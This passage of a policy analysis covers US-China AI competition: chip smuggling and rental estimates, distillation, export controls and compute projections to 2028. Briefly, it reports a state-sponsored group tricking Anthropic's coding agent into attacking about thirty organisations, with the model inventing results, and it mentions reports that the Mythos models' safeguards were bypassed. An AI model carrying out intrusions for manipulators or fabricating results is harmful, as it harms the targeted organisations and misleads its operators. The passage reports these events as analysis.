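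Nobody knows the detection rate, so Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of about 10% to 80%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender also discover earlier shipments. The full diversion model gave a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are much less certain, and it assumed 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when Washington had banned the H20 and the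 Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips, including nearly $400 million from a single reseller. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The resulting median was 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting, because both sets include some very high results that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but some of the same cases appear in both.

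ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e, mainly because it assumes a different mix of chips. Epoch AI counted 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more compute, because it assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Both studies build on a CNAS estimate for 2024, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. One case, the Supermicro indictment, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

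Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which is evidence of possible smuggling that does not depend on informants or prosecutors. At the price per unit of compute implied by the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The gap makes large-scale smuggling more plausible, but customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may be the same ones described in the indictments.

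There is much less direct evidence from buyers. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, lists at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutes. This is a tiny fraction of the totals in the models, but the biggest buyers are probably private companies, which don't have to publish their contracts.

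Estimates for 2026 are even more speculative. IFP assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Because that number matches 4% of IFP's 6.89 million B300-equivalents, it corresponds to nearly 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median for all earlier years combined. IFP's October breakdown suggests a smaller flow, since a fifth of 4.6 million H100e is only 920,000 across all years.

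Prices suggest that smuggled supply fell well short of demand in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 system costing about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, almost five times as much. In the cases Epoch AI studied, prices were at most about double.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips abroad was legal because US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. If a laboratory in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. BIS took the view in 2009 that a company selling computing power over a network is not exporting the computer to its customer. Epoch AI notes that such rentals were generally permitted unless the customer was on a sanctions list or the work was for a prohibited purpose.

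In October 2023, the US began requiring Chinese companies to get a licence to own advanced chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

The House of Representatives twice passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act, which would end the difference between owning and renting chips by bringing rentals under export law, but the first stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such broad power over a cross-border service. In November 2026 BIS used its existing powers to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

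Most of the known rented compute is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore had long been the region's data-centre hub, but it paused approvals for new sites from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity. Johor offered more of both at lower prices and was close enough to use Singapore's network connections. Malaysia was also not among the countries for which BIS began requiring licences in October 2023, so American companies could install Nvidia's best chips there without one.

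ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that three sites in Johor hold 94% of the compute tracked at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs the two largest and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Sites in Johor and Batam that likely have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

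Most of the evidence about who the tenants are is indirect. DayOne reports that 69% of its revenue comes from a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns.

Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House had already said that Moonshot used Blackwells in Thailand. Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, although existing leases could continue.

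### Why estimates of rented compute disagree

The published shares range from about a fifth to over a third, but the estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are much closer together:

| Estimate | Rented, H100e | China's total, H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| IFP, October 2026 | about 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
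| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million, in large clusters | at least 6 million (implied) | about 20% |

IFP's rounded totals give 22%, slightly below its published share. ChinaTalk's November total follows from its other figures, since 1.2 million would be a fifth of 6 million. Any rented chips outside large clusters would raise the total further. So most of the disagreement is about how much compute China has inside its borders. A falling share does not mean Chinese companies were renting less.

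The similar amounts may be partly a coincidence. If Chinese companies had already been renting a million H100e in April, the growth in Johor and Batam during the year should have taken the total well above 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's April estimate may have been too high, or it may have included clusters that were not yet running. ChinaTalk called remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" and simulated it from known projects, with a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

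Only the cloud companies know what share of their compute serves companies based in China. ChinaTalk asked all four large American providers for this figure, and none answered. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by over 60%. An increase of that size would make rentals about 38% of China's total compute, close to ChinaTalk's April figure.

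### What the largest training runs need

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of total compute suggests, because a larger proportion of them are in the large clusters that leading models need. In November, when ChinaTalk counted only compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share was a third instead of a fifth.

China's other sources of compute are less suited to this work. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots, such as the 200 or 300 at a time that one seller described to the New York Times, and Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them. The H20 is slow at arithmetic. Few Chinese laboratories have trained leading models on domestic chips; Expansión reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China up to 2025 were trained this way. The overseas data centres, by contrast, offer large clusters of Blackwells, which Chinese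 companies could not legally import.

Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk. The laboratories may have rented the chips or obtained them from smugglers, who have brought Blackwells into China.

Latency, the delay when data travels between China and a distant data centre, matters little for large training runs on rented chips, although ChinaTalk's April article cited it as a reason to doubt that the chips were much use for them. The chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre, and the laboratory only has to send the training data in and bring the finished model out. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 13 hours. Chinese restrictions on sending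 personal data abroad are a more serious obstacle.

The reported effects of the November rule also suggest that laboratories depend on rented compute for training. The laboratory Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 that month, but a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both companies have a reason to blame Washington for delays, and Zhipu's model was already behind schedule.

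Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are less exposed to the controls than smaller laboratories such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Hindustan Times reports that the three larger companies are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. The smaller laboratories have neither advantage, and they need to keep releasing new models to raise money because they make no profit.

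## Why 2028 became the date, and whether a compute lead decides the contest

The November 2026 rule on rented compute may have delayed a Chinese model by a few months. Such a delay matters most if something decisive is about to happen in AI. The people who chose 2028 expect AI systems to do much of AI research by about then. Each generation of models would help build the next, so a small lead could quickly become a large one.

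### Two forecasts behind the date

The AI Futures Project, an American group of forecasters, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's companion essay, *Why America Wins*, puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. Companies have set similar dates. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The date also depends on a forecast about chips. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of AI chips on its own only in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls well. If automated research arrives in 2028, Chinese laboratories will still need foreign chips, and Washington can withhold many of them. If it arrives in the 2030s, the forecasters agree that China will be in a strong position. Just Security notes that US intelligence agencies think China aims to displace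 the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put the year in a title. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, states that the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by then, and compares it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. The paper describes two versions of 2028:

- In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.
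- In the other, Washington has done little or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three of its main proposals. Chips that China can't buy or rent are available to other customers, including Anthropic, which needs a great many. Action against copying protects the models it sells, and a government campaign for American AI abroad would promote its products. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check it against the views of people with less at stake.

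Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that in January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Ding has heard since 2017 that such systems are two years away. The date has moved less than he suggests, since Anthropic wrote that the systems would have arrived by 2028, which could mean 2027. But he is right that the company gives no reason for the change.

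Other forecasts give much later dates. In a survey of about 2,800 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answer gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That survey is old, and it asked about a more demanding milestone than automated AI research. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that human-level AI was about a decade away. However, on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the latest updates suggest powerful AI may come sooner than they had thought.

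### What Claude Mythos changed in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Using the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

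Until then the case for a lead had relied mostly on what future models might do, but Mythos gave officials an existing model to point to. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Ding sees some validity in this, because Chinese rules require companies to report certain software flaws to the government. But he says it is unclear which companies and flaws the rules cover, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Some in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

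Washington soon acted on models as well as chips. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against copying American models, and a day later the White House issued a memo on the same subject. Mythos can't be the only cause of the bill and the memo, because Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of such copying in February.

The Commerce Department then treated a running model as an export. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible misuse by military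 intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards.

Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the Mythos requirement. It withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

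The order was poorly matched to its purpose. The Harvard Law Review points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, then applied it to foreigners from every country. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning, and the French president said that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The episode nevertheless shows that by June American officials thought keeping the best models from rivals was worth serious harm to allies.

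### What is known about military use in China

Anthropic reports that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is acquiring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that a Chinese company and the PLA's Unit 61716, which runs psychological warfare against Taiwan, have worked on a DeepSeek-based system. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers linked to the PLA and the defence industry have also published methods for copying models without being detected.

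This evidence is mostly purchases, partnerships and research papers. They show that the army wants these tools, but give little indication of whether the tools work in the field. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military unit can download a model and run it on a modest number of chips. Chip controls can therefore do little about the models China already has, and would mainly affect how good the next ones are.

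The best-documented Chinese operation used an American model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

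### From compute to power

The full argument for securing a compute lead by 2028 has four premises:

1. A country with more compute gets more capable models.
2. Compute also speeds up AI research, so a lead grows with time.
3. A lead of 12 to 24 months gives a lasting military and political advantage.
4. Controls on chips and on the copying of models can secure such a lead.

Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, makes the strongest claim. He predicts in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century, and he calls compute the most important input.

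### The gap between the best models

If compute determined capability, American models should be well ahead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index and measures China's lag by how long ago an American model first reached the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Comparisons between individual models are much less certain. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. But the margin of error for Qwen3 ran from 141.9 to 148.4, a range that includes the scores of several American models from that spring.

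Stanford's AI Index reported a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports scores of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. On this kind of scale, a 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The percentage gap means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the same gap would be 1.6%.

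In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in an Arena test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of the American lead. A week later the British and American governments published a joint test of the model's hacking skills. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed American models did so in about 20. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire put the gap in cyber ability at about six months.

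| Measure | Period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Arena scores | March 2026 | 39 points |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| US–UK cyber test of Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 6 months |

The British institute's figures come from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. All the estimates in months compare released models, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* proposes adding about two months to the American lead for this reason.

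### Compute and distillation

A lag of seven months looks small given how many more chips American laboratories have. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers one explanation, comparing compute to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. So Chinese laboratories could release a strong model every few months even with a severe shortage of chips.

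The other reply is that Chinese laboratories copy part of their progress through distillation. They send an American model many prompts and train their own models on its answers. CNAS says the American model can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data, or grade the Chinese model's attempts at a task. Grading is especially valuable for difficult work, such as rewriting a large program in another language, because only a strong model can judge whether the program still works.

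Chinese companies distil on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, 23 to 63 times the data DeepSeek is thought to have used for one important stage of training R1. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese companies collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

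The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation erases about half of the American lead, ChinaTalk reports. It found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that to about 6.5 months, roughly the lag that Epoch AI measured.

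Sixteen is four doublings, so these figures imply that each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The result depends heavily on which compute is counted. If all the chips available to each country are included, the United States has about five times as much compute as China. The formula then gives a lead of 7.5 months, which is close to the measured gap, so distillation is not needed to explain the gap. Comparing laboratories makes more sense than comparing countries, because laboratories train the models. But if the ratio of 16 is far too high, the estimate of 6.5 months could be far too high as well.

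There is little direct evidence of how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 answers from the company's best model. But a small model has much more to learn from a large one than Kimi K3 has from Claude. Measuring the effect properly would require training a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that outsiders lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. The researcher Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

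Distillation gives China some of the benefit of American compute. It does not refute the premise that capability follows compute, because the copied skills come from a model that took a great deal of compute to train.

Talent could also make up for a shortage of chips. China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers, but many of them work in the United States. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have less compute for testing ideas.

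### Whether a lead grows

By the same formula, a lead of 12 months requires about 13 times as much compute as the rival has, and a lead of 24 months requires about 167 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute, which works out to a lead of about 11 months even if distillation stopped. The upper part of Anthropic's range therefore depends on the lead growing over time.

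Anthropic expects this because finding better algorithms takes compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and as AI does more of the research, chips begin to replace researchers. AI Futures Project imagines a laboratory whose AI systems provide a thousand times as much research talent as before, with each system as good as the best human. Even then, it expects research to go only 25 times as fast, because the number of chips limits how many experiments the laboratory can run. China's larger number of researchers would matter little compared with a lead in chips.

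Faster research can widen a laboratory's lead in ability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose one laboratory is seven months ahead of its rival, and research doubles in speed once models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first, and in the seven months before its rival gets there, it makes progress that would have taken 14 months at the old pace. The difference in ability has doubled, but the rival is still seven months behind, and its research now doubles in speed too. The lead in months grows only if the follower, because it has fewer chips, moves through each stage more slowly than the leader did.

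Ideas also spread, and sometimes followers only need to learn that a thing can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first. Up to mid-2026, the American lead in AI capabilities showed no sign of growing, although American companies were adding far more chips than Chinese companies were.

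The reply is that past experience may be a poor guide, because AI had not yet automated much research. Once it does, a company could keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one, and rivals would have nothing to distil. That is possible, but it requires much better security than American laboratories have had. The AI Futures Project assumes in its own scenario that China steals both research secrets and finished models.

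A national total is also a poor guide to who will get there first, because training and research depend on how much compute a single project can use. AI Futures Project estimates that the leading American company will have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and 2027. If China put two-thirds of its 15% share into one national project, that project would have 10%. The American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, compared with a fivefold advantage between the two countries. By the formula, a twofold advantage gives a lead of about three months.

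Chinese users appear to have enough compute for such a project, but combining it would be difficult. Two-thirds of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributed to them in April 2026 is about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. However, over a third of the 2.8 million was in other countries, the rest was a mixture of Huawei and Nvidia chips in many places, and much of it was serving customers. American companies could also pool their chips, and they would have more of them.

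### What a lead of one or two years is worth

A rival 18 months behind will take 18 months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will have moved on. The lead gives a lasting advantage only if it lets the leader do something in the meantime that the rival can't undo. Anthropic expects democracies to use the time to set the rules for AI, strengthen their computer networks and attract allies. It also believes that a military can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years".

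Ding objects most strongly to this. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that each took decades to spread through the economy. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, and mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons. He expects AI to be similar, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Even at OpenAI, three engineers whose software was written entirely by AI spent their Fridays for a time cleaning up bad code.

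Hacking is an exception because both the tools and the targets are software, so someone with a better model can use it the same day. A few months' lead also has a clear defensive use, since companies can fix the flaws the model finds before a rival has one that can find them. Part of that benefit remains after the rival catches up. But the benefit depends on how fast companies install the fixes, and many still run systems with flaws that have been public for years.

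Some think a compute lead matters less than adoption. According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that the best models will decide the contest, while China's is betting on spreading cheap, adequate models through its economy and selling them abroad. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models and manufacturing reinforce each other. Cheap models make it easier to automate factories and robots, which then produce data for better models. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year on record, nearly nine times as many as the United States.

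Ding thinks China is weaker at adoption than this suggests. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's army uses civilian technology less efficiently than the US military does. Both views can be right if China is good at automating factories but slower at putting software into offices and small companies. Compute still matters under either view, but a lead in training compute is worth less if adoption decides the contest, because inference can use weaker chips than training.

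The political part of the premise has less evidence behind it. Anthropic argues that the country with the best AI will shape the world's rules for it, and that stronger AI would let governments repress people with fewer human enforcers. The second claim is plausible, but China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with face recognition and other tools much weaker than today's leading models, and it would still have those tools if the US led. Ding also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

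### Whether controls can secure the lead

Four years of chip controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. War on the Rocks published an argument that distillation makes traditional export controls insufficient, because copying a skill takes much less compute than developing it. Software is also hard to contain. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

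Defenders of the controls answer that Washington has never enforced them properly. China has smuggled chips, rented them abroad and copied American models through distillation, and all three can be made harder. Efforts in late 2026 are a first test of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. BIS restricted rented compute in November.

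The early signs favour the defenders. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on 27 November that the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine. On an index of general ability by the company Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. But the company had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores. The limits on rentals and on distillation came within weeks of each other, so it will also be hard to tell which caused any widening.

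The defences may not hold, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk explains that hiding a model's reasoning works best when the answer is a single number, as in a maths problem. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes on the customer's machine. A Chinese laboratory can run the code to check it, then train on whatever works. Coding is also the skill most relevant to automating AI research.

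Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that one reason was to avoid angering the White House. Another was that copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. If he is right, effective defences against distillation would slow Chinese laboratories at first but also push them towards their own research.

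The value of the controls therefore depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the United States benefits from the controls before they have done much to speed up Chinese chipmaking. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks likely, China may have an independent chip industry by then.

### The risk of speeding up the race

Anthropic argues that a large American lead makes AI safer, because if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Ding is not convinced, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes makes a race safer and sometimes more dangerous.

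Another difficulty is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On that reasoning, a small lead is too valuable to risk, and someone can always argue for extending a larger one. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

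Racing ahead may not widen the lead much. If Chinese laboratories do about half of their catching up by learning from American models, each new American release also helps them. ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which American companies hold new models back for six extra months of safety testing. Chinese laboratories would also have to wait six months longer to copy those models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change. That reasoning would fail if most Chinese progress is homegrown.

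The AI Futures Project wants Washington to make chip enforcement a higher priority than national defence, but it would prefer the United States and China to stop racing and agree on rules for developing AI. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to get China to cooperate, especially if checking such an agreement relied on devices built into the chips.

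## Who is projected to hold the most compute in 2028

The main projections all show the United States with more AI compute than China in 2028, from about five times as much to about a hundred times as much. The range is this wide largely because some projections count only the chips made in a given year, while others count every chip a country can use.

### New chips in 2026 and 2028

China's output of AI chips in 2028 will depend mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can make. Epoch AI therefore based its forecast on how many silicon wafers CXMT, the main Chinese producer, is likely to use for HBM, which is about 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then estimated how much usable memory those wafers would yield, and how many Ascend chips Huawei could finish with its share of that memory. It calculated Nvidia's output similarly, from Nvidia's share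 of the world's HBM.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s and Nvidia nearly 100 million, which would reduce that figure to about 1%.

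Huawei's share of AI compute appears to fall from 4% in 2026 to 1% in 2028, mainly because Epoch AI counts different chips in each year. The 2026 figure includes chips built with stockpiled Korean memory, smuggled memory, and ordinary memory slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 2028 figure includes only chips with Chinese HBM. If only those chips are counted in both years, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5% to 1%. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

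Huawei does better when its output is measured by how fast its chips read from memory. That output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei would produce 0.9% to 2.3% as much compute as all American chip companies combined in 2026, the only year it compared, measured in units of Nvidia's B300. This is lower than Epoch AI's 4%, partly because the institute included Google, Amazon and AMD on the American side, and partly because it expected Huawei to produce less than half the compute that Epoch AI expected.

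### Projections of national totals

A country's total also depends on the chips it already has and on those it imports, smuggles or rents. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the chips installed in the United States with all the chips Chinese companies can use, including rented ones. It tests two policies:

- If President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies, the US lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.
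- If Washington restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead in 2027 is 12 times instead of 6. By 2030 it is between 5 and 17 times, depending on how well Chinese factories do.

If the lead changes steadily between those years, it would be 5 to 6 times in 2028 under the looser policy and 9 to 13 times under the stricter one. The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites for tighter controls is within the stricter policy's range.

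Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures compute in gigawatts of power. It projects that Europe's share of the world total will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031, when China would have 15% and the United States a little under 70%. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. The forecast puts China's current share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents (H100e). It also counts the two regions differently, as its figure for China starts from who owns the chips and its figure for Europe from where data centres are located.

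In early 2025 the American market research company IDC forecast, with the Chinese server maker Inspur, that China would have about 2,782 exaflops of AI computing power in 2028, counted in 16-bit operations. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second, and an H100 performs 989 trillion, so the forecast amounts to 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users already had that much in April 2026. IDC's forecast either was far too low or left out much of what Chinese companies smuggle and rent.

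| Projection | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's yearly output against Nvidia's, in H100e | under 4% in 2026, about 1% in 2028 |
| Institute for Progress | Huawei's yearly output against all American companies', in B300s | 0.9% to 2.3% in 2026 |
| Estimate cited by Anthropic | US compute against China's, with tighter controls | 11 times |
| Rhodium Group | chips in the US against chips Chinese companies can use | 6 to 12 times in 2027, 3 to 17 times in 2030 |
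| Europe 2031 | regional shares of the world total, in gigawatts | Europe 8% in 2028; China 15% in 2031 |
| IDC | China's AI computing power, in 16-bit exaflops | about 2,782 in 2028 |

### A worked projection

A rough projection for the end of 2028 needs only a starting stock and two years of additions:

compute at the end of 2028 = compute in late 2026 + additions in 2027 + additions in 2028

In October 2026 the United States had more than 30 million H100 equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. China had 4.6 million that month, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to the Institute for Progress.

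Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia imply that the company will produce about 48 million H100e in 2027, if growth is steady, and 100 million in 2028. If 72% of this output goes to the United States, as it has since 2022, the American total will rise by 107 million to 137 million. This estimate excludes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Chinese factories might add 1 million in 2027 and 2 million in 2028, including chips from Huawei's rivals and chips with ordinary memory. Neither country's estimate accounts for old chips wearing out.

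Under strict controls, China loses its rented chips and can't import or smuggle new ones. Under looser controls, it buys H200s at the rate BIS approved them from December 2025 to May 2026, about 1.8 million a year, and smuggling continues at about 0.7 million H100e a year. ServerNews reports a projection, made before the November rule, that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. At the same growth rate, it would reach 7.8 million by the end of 2028.

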